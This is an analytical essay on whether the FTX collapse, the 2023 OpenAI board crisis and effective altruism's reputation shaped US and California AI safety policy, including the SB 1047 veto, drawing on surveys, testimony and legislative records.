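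In 2025, 65–70% of the few people who knew of EA viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively. FTX seems to have hurt EA's reputation with this group, since those who had also heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, against 5.6 among those who had not. The comparison rests on perhaps fifty people, and people who follow financial scandals may differ from the others in many ways. But West reports a similar difference in February and March 2023, when Americans who knew about both EA and FTX thought less of EA than those who knew only about EA, though this result is also very uncertain.

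Results among students were similar. Rethink Priorities surveyed students between November 2022 and February 2023, while the scandal was prominent in the news. Of the 233 who had come across EA, only 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what EA meant or where they had heard of it. One reader of West's post objected that these questions would miss people who thought less of EA because of the scandal but had no reason to say so, and that it would have been better to ask directly about concerns. That seems right, so 13 probably undercounts the students who thought less of EA because of the scandal.

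In its 2025 survey, Rethink Priorities read a short description of EA to people who had never heard of it, and they reacted slightly less favorably than respondents had in 2024. The drop was largest among Republicans. It is hard to attribute to FTX because these people had no memory of EA's scandals, so something else had made them less receptive. The description lists AI among EA's causes, along with poverty and factory farming, but the survey results don't establish which part put people off.

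### How its own members saw it

The damage inside the movement was much greater. Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,312 members of the EA community in December 2022. Its *FTX Community Response Survey Results* shows that average satisfaction was about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than respondents remembered it being before the crisis. One of the researchers gave a more telling figure in a reply to West: among 951 people with ratings for both dates, 43% had become less satisfied and 4% more satisfied. Thirty-one per cent had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures. Only 25% said the crisis had given them doubts about EA's principles.

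People who had left in disgust were presumably less likely to fill in the form, though the angriest of those who remained may have been more likely to. The Centre for Effective Altruism later reported moderate declines in engagement with its programmes in 2023 and 2024, then growth of 20–25% in 2025. So the movement was shrinking during part of the period when AI safety was gaining influence in government, and growing again in the year of the federal reversal. This is the opposite of what one would expect if AI safety's influence depended closely on the movement's health.

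Thirty-eight per cent of respondents said the crisis had made them less likely to associate themselves with EA publicly, a less noticed result that may matter most for politics. If many people working on AI policy also became less open about their ties to EA, they would have been harder to attack in 2023 but easier to attack later, because an opponent who discovered the connection could accuse them of hiding it. Whether they did so is speculation, but this mechanism is more specific than a general loss of reputation.

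### Were policymakers ever asked?

No published survey seems to have measured what legislators or senior officials thought of EA before and after the collapse. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because the causal claim depends far more on the views of a few hundred people in government than on those of several thousand ordinary Americans.

West had heard claims that people in policy were "unusually spooked by FTX" and found them plausible, but suspected that effective altruists in policy jobs overestimated how much outsiders cared about the movement's troubles. Another commenter thought that people close to EA, such as AI researchers and people in the Bay Area technology industry, could have become much more hostile to it than its members or the general public. Neither had data on this. Anyone who had taken Bankman-Fried's money, or whose colleagues had, had a reason to pay attention.

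The closest thing to a survey of officials before and after the collapse is about AI. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, with a much larger increase among Republicans (from 43% to 68%) than among Democrats (from 75% to 84%). The share of officials who expected AI's long-term effects to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

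ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys and is the obvious explanation for the shift. Hatz and colleagues did not ask about EA, and county commissioners don't write federal policy. Their results do rule out a general turn against AI regulation among Republican officeholders in the seven months after FTX failed. Many of those officials came to support regulation, whatever they had heard about Bankman-Fried.

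### A very good year for AI safety

The events of 2023 are the strongest evidence against the necessity claim. Governments did more about AI safety in the twelve months after the bankruptcy than in any year before it. Hatz and colleagues cite counts showing that members of Congress proposed 181 AI-related bills in 2023, up from 88 in 2022. State legislators introduced 191, a 440% increase, and 14 became law. Few of these bills dealt with catastrophic risk, and many concerned issues such as deepfakes in political advertising. But Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit, both within a year of the bankruptcy, did address the dangers that effective altruists worried about.

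Bankman-Fried's trial lasted about a month, and the jury convicted him on 2 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit ended. He was back in the news just as governments were making their largest commitments to AI safety. If association with him could have frightened ministers away from the subject, it would most likely have done so then.

People with EA ties also kept their access to policymakers. In October 2023, eleven months after FTX's collapse made the arrest of EA's most famous donor almost certain, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* criticized them for having too much influence. They would not have drawn that complaint if EA's reputation had led policymakers to shun them.

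This does not refute the necessity claim. ChatGPT created so much demand for AI policy that this demand could have hidden a real loss of influence. The claim also concerns 2025, and a cause can take more than two years to have an effect. But anyone who defends the claim now has to explain the delay.

### Damage that waits

One explanation is that a bad reputation can do little harm until someone has a reason to bring it up. In 2023 both parties wanted to hear about AI risk, and few people had much to gain from discrediting those who warned about it. By 2025 the people in power wanted fewer rules. They could point out that the cause's most famous donor was in prison, which might have persuaded undecided officials.

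This is a reasonable account of how reputations work in politics, but it implies that the scandal had no effect until opponents of regulation came to power, and by then they already had their own reasons to act. The account can support the claim that FTX made the turn easier or faster. Supporting the claim that FTX was necessary would require showing that those opponents could not have won the argument without it, which is hard to show because Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress from January 2025.

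A claim of dormancy can also be used to excuse any absence of evidence. If the damage is invisible until it has an effect, a quiet 2023 supports the theory as much as a bad 2023 would have. The theory is useful only if it predicts traces that a rival explanation would not.

If the FTX scandal had a delayed effect on AI policy, the people who later used it should have kept discussing it in the meantime. Private briefings, opposition research and speeches from 2023 and 2024 should connect FTX with AI safety well before the decisions they supposedly influenced. Neither of the obvious candidates fits, because Weiss-Blatt's article on the 2024 backlash barely mentions the fraud and Sacks's podcast remarks came too late.

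If officials were reacting to FTX, EA-linked groups should also have lost meetings, invitations and grants sooner than safety advocates without EA ties who were asking for the same things. A new administration that simply disliked regulation would have shut out both groups. Nobody appears to have made this comparison, although lobbying disclosures and witness lists would allow a rough version. Helen Toner's Senate testimony is only one case, and Democrats controlled the chamber at the time.

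Finally, if the scandals caused the policy turn, somebody should have changed position. The clearest evidence would be a legislator who supported an AI safety measure and withdrew that support because they learned of its EA backing. An official who had always opposed the measure and added an insult about FTX is evidence only for the rhetoric claim.

In Rethink Priorities' surveys, the share of Americans who had heard of FTX fell from about 19% in summer 2024 to 16% in early 2025, a period that included the election and the revocation of Biden's order. A delayed effect of the collapse is therefore unlikely to have worked through voters, though it could have worked through officials and donors, who have longer memories.

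### The route through crypto

FTX's collapse could have changed AI policy through crypto politics alone, even if nobody in government had heard of effective altruism. On this account, the failure embarrassed American regulators, who then pursued other crypto companies. The industry's wealthy supporters turned against the Biden administration and helped Donald Trump. He made a friendly investor, David Sacks, his adviser on both crypto and AI, and Sacks loosened policy on both.

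The first step in the chain, from FTX's collapse to a crackdown on crypto, is plausible. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued the exchanges Binance and Coinbase in June 2023, seven months after FTX's bankruptcy. The collapse had shown that customers could lose their money, and it had removed a donor with friends in both parties. But the SEC had sued another large crypto company, Ripple, in December 2020, when FTX was still growing. Some version of the crackdown was therefore already under way, and FTX at most made it harsher.

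The evidence that the crackdown moved donors to Trump is weaker. They had a clear motive, as Trump promised at a bitcoin conference in July 2024 to dismiss the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, and the audience cheered. But Fairshake, the industry's largest political committee, supported congressional candidates from both parties and stayed out of the presidential race. Investors who did support Trump had other grievances, about tax, merger and AI policy, and many of them owned shares in both crypto and AI companies. Showing that crypto enforcement decided their choice would require statements from the donors, or evidence that those with the most invested in crypto and the least in AI moved furthest toward Trump.

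It is even harder to show that their support affected who won, or that it led to one person holding both briefs. Combining them may only have reflected the interests of Sacks, who had invested in both industries.

Sacks indisputably held both the AI and crypto roles. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that is highly critical of him, says he co-wrote the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and co-chaired a White House working group on digital assets. The SEC dropped its cases against Binance, Coinbase and Ripple, and the Justice Department closed its crypto enforcement unit. Sacks left the adviser's post in March 2026 to co-chair the president's council on science and technology. The group's hostility to him doesn't change the fact that the same official helped loosen policy on both industries. He could have shaped what replaced Biden's AI order, but the Republican platform had already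 promised to repeal the order in July 2024, about five months before Trump chose him for the job.

| Link | Evidence for it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| FTX's collapse led to a crackdown on crypto | Major lawsuits within seven months, though enforcement began earlier | Moderate, for a harsher crackdown |
| The crackdown moved crypto donors to Trump | Clear motive and an open appeal by Trump, but donors had other reasons | Weak to moderate |
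| Their support won him the election or created the joint post | Sequence only | Very weak |
| The joint post changed AI policy | Sacks co-wrote the AI Action Plan, but the promise to revoke Biden's order came before his appointment | Strong for the plan, weak for the revocation |

This causal chain is less certain than any of its links, and two in the middle are weak. But it explains the delay more easily than the reputational explanation does, because lawsuits take months, donors act at elections, and presidents appoint advisers after they win. The two explanations also make different predictions about what would have happened if Bankman-Fried had been a fraudster with no interest in philanthropy. The reputational explanation implies that AI policy in 2025 would have been friendlier to safety, while the crypto explanation implies that it would have been much the same.

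## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

The OpenAI crisis is a better candidate than FTX for a scandal that changed AI policy. Its timing fits better, it happened at the company that made ChatGPT, and it set people worried about catastrophic AI risk against a chief executive whom senators had questioned six months earlier.

### Five days in November

OpenAI had an unusual structure in which a nonprofit board, whose mission was to make advanced AI benefit humanity, controlled a company that sold AI products. By November 2023 the board had six members. Three were insiders. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman ran the business, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors who owned no shares. They were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for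 Security and Emerging Technology.

Toner and McCauley had clear EA ties, which Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* described during the crisis. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy and had taken over Holden Karnofsky's board seat. McCauley was on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that had agreed to repay its FTX money. D'Angelo had a much weaker link, as a board member of Asana, the software company that Dustin Moskovitz founded. By that standard Altman was EA-linked too, since he had led a $50 million investment in Asana in 2016.

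On Friday 17 November the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. By Monday Microsoft had hired Altman, and more than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. The share threatening to quit eventually passed 90%, according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*. Altman got his job back on Tuesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and D'Angelo kept his.

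### What part safety played

OpenAI's reconstituted board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between Altman and the directors and "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their powers but hastily, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

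Testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI gives safety a larger part. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes a deposition in which a lawyer put six reasons for the dismissal to McCauley, who agreed with each. Four concerned safety procedures:

- Altman had dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He had said that OpenAI's internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had not approved them all.
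- He had not disclosed that a GPT-4 test in India went ahead without a safety review.
- He had claimed that the legal department saw no need to review GPT-4 Turbo.

The remaining two were that Altman had not told the board before releasing ChatGPT and that he had falsely claimed McCauley wanted Toner to leave.

Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, supported the allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, testifying that Altman had wrongly told her the lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board (Dupré 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). She had also supplied most of the screenshots for Sutskever's 52-page memo to the independent directors. The memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever conceded in his deposition that he never checked the GPT-4 Turbo story with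 the lawyer concerned (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

These accounts can be reconciled, because a director could think GPT-4 Turbo harmless and still object to being told a falsehood about its safety review. Many of the alleged lies were about safety, but little in the testimony suggests that the board thought a particular model was dangerous or wanted to slow AI down. Toner testified to a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour rather than a single decisive act (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

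The witnesses were defending their own decisions, and Musk owned a rival AI company. Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026). But it ruled on Musk's claim that the company had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

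### How it became an "EA coup"

SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) used the word "coup" in its headline on the day the board dismissed Altman. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup" (Piedmont Exedra). Within days, Brian Armstrong of Coinbase had called the dismissal an EA coup.

The board explained almost nothing, so anyone who wanted a motive had to infer one from the directors' careers. On the Monday, Understanding AI assumed that all four directors believed they were protecting humanity from superhuman AI, and said the events were hard to understand without considering Open Philanthropy's influence. The assumption about their motives was reasonable at the time, but it was not based on anything the directors had said.

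Some later evidence fits an EA explanation. In October 2023 Toner had co-written a paper that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Altman tried to remove her from the board over it. After the dismissal, Anthropic expressed "excitement" about a possible merger with OpenAI, according to Sutskever's testimony in Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Sutskever also recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Toner answered, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Few ordinary company directors would say that, and her answer helps explain why the board held out over the weekend, though not why it acted on Friday.

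The origins of the dismissal fit an EA explanation much less well. Toner testified that it started when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman. Sutskever thought D'Angelo was most likely the one who had asked him for the memo, and the evidence came largely from Murati. Sutskever, D'Angelo and Murati are not known as effective altruists. Two of the four votes for dismissal came from people with EA ties. The dismissal could not have passed without those votes, but it also needed Sutskever's and D'Angelo's. The board had the authority to dismiss its chief executive, so this was not a coup in any ordinary sense.

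A false story can still do political damage if officials believe it. But while the crisis could discredit the people who warned about AI, it could also strengthen the case for the regulation they wanted. If a board set up to restrain an AI company could not survive a week of resistance from employees and investors, perhaps governments had to do the job. IMD, a Swiss business school, drew that lesson while quoting online descriptions of the directors as "hopelessly idealistic" and "embarrassingly inept". On the day Altman returned, Chatham House's *The drama at OpenAI shows that AI governance remains in the hands* (2023) reported that technology enthusiasts scorned the board while their opponents called for rapid regulation.

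### Politico's reporting came first

Hostile attention to EA's role in AI policy began before the crisis. In September 2023 Politico described how "Silicon Valley doomers" were shaping Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's AI plans. A month later it published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, five weeks before the board dismissed Altman.

The October article contained most of the charges that EA's opponents later used. A former chairman of the board that oversees congressional ethics complained that the fellowship programme seemed designed to mask its ties to Open Philanthropy. Horizon denied any screening, but a 2022 Open Philanthropy document had said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The same document said it valued ideological diversity. Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher whom Politico called a well-known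 effective altruist, had sent a plan for licensing advanced AI to about 40 congressional staff members and asked other recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND said this was because the plan was unfinished.

The article also called effective altruism a movement made famous by "disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried". This linked the fraud to AI policy in print well before the 2025 reversal, and congressional staff presumably read it. The link helps the scandal explanation pass its hoop test, but it shows only that officials could have made the connection.

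The critics in Politico's article mostly wanted more regulation, but of a different kind. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. The OpenAI crisis made the article's complaint about hidden influence more vivid and added a charge of incompetence.

### What governments did next

If the crisis had discredited AI safety in government, the following six months should contain some sign of retreat.

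| Date | Official action |
|---|---|
| Dec 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act |
| 14 Dec 2023 | Six leaders of the House Science Committee question how the new US AI Safety Institute will award research money |
| Jan 2024 | Four senators, two from each party, ask for $10 million for the institute |
| 22 Feb 2024 | Six representatives, three from each party, ask for an additional $10 million to set it up |
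| Mar 2024 | Majority leader Chuck Schumer announces up to $10 million for it |
| Apr 2024 | The Commerce Department names Paul Christiano to the institute's leadership, despite reported objections to his EA ties |
| May 2024 | In Seoul, governments pledge more safety institutes, and companies including OpenAI promise safety frameworks |

Most of this continued what governments had started before the crisis. The EU had been negotiating its law for years, and the American institute dated from early November, so both could have gone ahead despite a real loss of confidence. The requests for money are better evidence because they were new, optional and public, although ten million dollars is a small sum by federal standards.

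Two months after the OpenAI crisis, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, three of the four senators in Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024), signed a public request for more AI safety money. They presented it as a way to keep the United States competitive. The three were Schumer's lieutenants on AI, and Politico had exposed their EA-funded fellows in October, so they had more reason than almost anyone in Congress to fear association with effective altruism.

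### The House letter and the Christiano dispute

Two episodes from these months look at first like traces of the crisis in official decisions.

Leaders of the House Science Committee sent their letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that housed the new safety institute. The six signatories were the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and the leaders of two subcommittees (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). They wrote that AI safety research had weaknesses, including self-referential findings, little rigorous criticism and disagreement over basic definitions (COSSA, *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*). A footnote cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example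 of research that had not gone through academic peer review.

The dispute behind the letter began before Altman's dismissal, although the letter came four weeks after it and looks like fallout because it criticised work from an EA-funded think tank. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* quotes a spokesperson for Lucas, who said that NIST had told committee staff on 2 November, fifteen days before the dismissal, about plans to fund two outside groups without any apparent competition. Staff grew more worried when NIST did not mention the plans at a public session on 17 November, the day of the dismissal, or at a briefing in December.

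EA may still have been part of the background. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) connected the letter to RAND's EA ties and to news that RAND had helped shape Biden's executive order, so Politico's October article could have made the committee more suspicious. But the signatories wanted fair grants and better research from the institute, and they do not seem to have wanted it to do less. Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, who both signed the letter, led the February request for extra money, and Lofgren joined them (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024)).

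The Christiano dispute was explicitly about effective altruism. Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and pioneered a standard method for training models on human feedback. Before the crisis, OpenAI had considered adding him to its board as one of several safety experts. In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported outrage within the agency over his expected appointment to the institute. According to the article, employees feared that his association with EA and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity, and some had allegedly threatened to resign.

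The report of a staff revolt at NIST relied on two anonymous sources, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment* doubted that the sources worked at NIST. Another thought that threats to resign justified the word "revolt". Even on the least generous reading, somebody close to the agency thought that calling a government appointee an "effective altruist" would work as an objection to the appointment.

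Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Christiano despite the objections, and the department's announcement, reproduced in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces expansion*, listed his technical achievements. The EA label was already a liability in 2024, but not enough of one to block a qualified candidate whom the person deciding wanted to appoint. The reported objections concerned beliefs and objectivity, and could have come from Politico's reporting, FTX or an ordinary dislike of speculative science as easily as from the OpenAI crisis.

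### A larger lobby on the other side

Some members of Congress became more sceptical about catastrophic AI risk in the months after the crisis. In 2024 Politico reported on a loosely coordinated lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta, with support from the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. The campaigners argued that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict safety rules would give America's lead in AI to China.

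Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by advanced AI and called for regulation. By the time of Politico's report, he was co-chairing the House task force on AI and said fear alone was not enough to justify legislation. He wanted to know what harm Congress would be trying to stop. Obernolte, who chaired the task force and had spent months talking to IBM and its allies, called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path" and said his colleagues had become more realistic about the risks.

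Lieu supported strong measures and then drew back, as the scandal explanation would predict. But he cited the lack of a specific threat, and Politico credited the lobbying. Neither he nor Obernolte mentioned the OpenAI board in the remarks Politico published. Both had also signed February's request for safety institute money, so they doubted licensing but did not oppose AI safety work in general. The crisis may have made the lobbyists' case easier to believe, but they had large commercial reasons to make it anyway and the money to keep making it.

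### OpenAI without its safety-minded directors

The crisis could also have influenced policy by changing OpenAI, whatever officials thought of effective altruism. The company lost three directors who had worried about safety, became more commercial, and then used its influence against rules it had once requested.

The first part of this is well supported. After Altman's return the board included Bret Taylor, whom he had proposed as a director before, and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. In March 2024 OpenAI added three more directors, with backgrounds in philanthropy, law and consumer technology. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at the company, testified that she had worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. In May OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling future AI systems under Sutskever and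 Jan Leike. Less than ten days later it announced a new safety committee, as Fortune (2024) reported.

OpenAI's position on regulation changed over roughly the same period. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that regulation was "essential". In August 2024 the company was lobbying against California's SB 1047, which the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls a "minor safety provision". AI Now attributes the change to a shift of political power towards deregulation. That may explain Altman's testimony in 2025, but Biden was still president and his safety order was in force when OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047.

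Commercial pressure explains the change at least as well as the loss of the directors does, and it started earlier. While negotiating its $10 billion investment, before the crisis, Microsoft told Altman that OpenAI had to bring in $100 million in revenue to secure the money, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes. ChatGPT's success then led OpenAI to shift computing resources from research to serving customers. OpenAI's earlier enthusiasm for regulation may have been partly commercial too. Critics cited by Politico pointed out in 2023 that a licensing scheme would protect the leading companies from new competitors. The same motive could therefore have led OpenAI to support licences for everybody and later oppose duties that fell mainly on itself.

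Other AI companies offer a rough comparison. Meta lobbied against strict safety rules without having lost any safety-minded directors in a boardroom fight. Anthropic had kept its founders and its safety-focused governance, but it also opposed SB 1047 at first. It later wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. So an AI company did not need a crisis like OpenAI's to resist the bill. But Anthropic ended up closer to supporting it than OpenAI did, perhaps partly because its safety advocates were better protected. The crisis may therefore still have contributed to OpenAI's opposition.

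The crisis's effect on policy depends on what the old board would have done if it had never dismissed Altman. The board was already deadlocked over new members because Altman proposed people from commercial start-ups and other directors wanted a safety expert. It also had little control over the company. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Directors who were not told about a launch as important as ChatGPT's would probably not have had much say in OpenAI's lobbying.

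## California's SB 1047 veto and the law that followed

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill whose best-known sponsor had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy. A year later he signed a lighter bill by the same author, even though one of its sponsors was a group led by the man who had run the FTX Future Fund. If EA's reputation caused the veto, it should have hurt the second bill at least as much.

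### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and expensive modifications to such models. It was meant to prevent "critical harm": mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage; and other disasters on that scale.

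Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, make sure it could be shut down, and write and publish a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent that harm. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

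Under the bill, the attorney general could sue violators. If a violation caused harm or put public safety at imminent risk, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold, those penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million, plus any damages a court awarded. The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations, protected whistleblowers, and provided for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

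California lets outside groups formally sponsor bills, and SB 1047 had three sponsors: the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the youth movement Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. After the veto, they issued a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). CAIS has the clearest EA link, through its Open Philanthropy grants. Economic Security was an ordinary progressive nonprofit that contributed the idea of CalCompute, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account based on anonymous supporters of the bill.

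The Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32–1 in May 2024. The bill was amended over the summer, and *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* reports that the Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August and the Senate approved the changes 30–9 the next day. The bill needed 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate.

### The arguments about content

Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributes much of the industry's objection to liability, since companies did not want to answer in court for harm done with their models. The investors at Andreessen Horowitz warned in an open letter that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development", because a developer that gives a model away cannot control what others do with it.

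Three prominent AI researchers, Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, also opposed SB 1047. Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that critics thought the state should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves, and feared that vague wording would leave developers unsure what the law required. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, agreed with the aim of making developers accountable but objected that the drafting overlooked models built by public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers.

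Members of Congress rarely intervene in state bills, but several California Democrats did so on SB 1047, including Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren. From the New World quotes Lofgren's objections that the bill had little evidence behind it, that its liability rules would hurt open-source developers, that its thresholds were arbitrary, and that protection against nuclear and biological weapons was a federal job.

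Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found that some criticism of the bill misdescribed its shutdown rule, what it meant by perjury and which developers it covered. These arguments were all about what the law would do, and someone who had never heard of effective altruism could have made them.

### Effective altruism as an argument

Other opponents attacked the people behind the bill. Garry Tan, the head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, answered a list of EA-affiliated supporters with "EA just doing EA things." In July 2024, Pirate Wires' *California's Controversial AI Bill* suggested that Gray Swan, an AI security company co-founded by CAIS director Dan Hendrycks, might profit from the compliance work that his own bill would create.

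Gray Swan (2024) replied that it took no position on SB 1047 and would not become a compliance auditor. Hendrycks still gave up his entire stake, which Astral Codex Ten values at about $20 million, to avoid any appearance of a conflict. The best-documented effect of the personal attacks was a financial loss for the bill's supporters, not a loss of votes.

Dean Ball, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, made the most developed case. He wrote that CAIS had drafted the bill "in all but name", and that Wiener was listening to a small, insular community while ignoring nearly everyone else in AI. Ball traced the relationship back to housing policy. Open Philanthropy had given $500,000 to California YIMBY, a group that campaigns for more homes, by the time it sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. (Newsom signed that bill in 2021, so he had at least once approved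 a law with an EA-funded sponsor, though that was before FTX fell.)

Ball never mentions Bankman-Fried or the OpenAI board. He complains that effective altruists had money, access and strange beliefs, which would have been true without either scandal. He attributes Washington's loss of enthusiasm for AI regulation to a series of Senate forums that began in the autumn of 2023 and included more than 150 people from AI companies, universities, unions and elsewhere. He thinks hearing from a wider range of experts calmed senators down.

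The scandal explanation has some support here, because calling a bill "EA" is an insult only if EA already has a bad reputation, and FTX had done much to give it one. Goldman could call the movement "controversial" without explaining why. But critics had also been calling EA a secretive elite for reasons unrelated to fraud, so we can't tell from Tan's remark which of EA's faults he had in mind.

### What Newsom gave as his reasons

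Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, made four main objections:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous.
- It might curtail innovation that served the public good.
- It applied strict standards even to basic functions, without considering whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.
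- It was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, and rules needed to keep pace with the technology.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He cited the US AI Safety Institute as an example of evidence-based work. Paul Christiano, whose EA ties had drawn objections that spring, was on the institute's leadership team.

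The veto message does not mention effective altruism, the sponsors or their funding, though a formal letter to the Senate was an unlikely place for such a complaint. Many of the bill's supporters thought the message was insincere in any case. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that practically nobody had opposed SB 1047 for failing to regulate small models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* and suspected that lobbying and presidential ambition were behind the veto.

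The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that Facebook and Google had spent nearly $800,000 in six months lobbying on SB 1047 and dozens of other measures. Ron Conway, an investor who had given Newsom more than $100,000 to fight a recall election, reportedly worked hard to kill the bill. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of the governor, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. Days before the veto, Newsom told an interviewer that the decision on a bill like this "depends on who the last person on the call was".

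Most of the people who blame money for the veto had supported the bill, and they have reason to prefer that explanation because losing to billionaires is more flattering than losing for lack of trust. Still, insiders who had watched the campaign closely told Astral Codex Ten about donors and political favours. If the EA label had seriously hurt the bill in the governor's office, at least some of them would probably have complained about it.

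### Did the EA link change a vote?

One state senator voted against SB 1047 in May, and nine did in August. The Senate has forty seats and at most seven members did not vote in May, so at least one senator must have moved from yes to no. The attacks on CAIS and Hendrycks came between the two votes, but so did the industry campaign, the letters from Congress and the amendments. Senators who voted no in August may also have disliked the bill all along.

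BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* publishes the roll call for the final vote. Comparing it with the May roll call would identify any senators who switched. Their floor speeches, letters to constituents and staff notes might explain why. No senator is known to have cited the sponsors' EA ties.

In the governor's case, the useful records would be notes of his calls, messages from Conway and Kinney, and the staff memos he read before deciding. A memo that connected CAIS with Bankman-Fried or the OpenAI board would be nearly conclusive evidence that the scandals influenced the veto. Lobbying disclosures won't help much, because they list the bills and the amounts spent but not the arguments lobbyists made.

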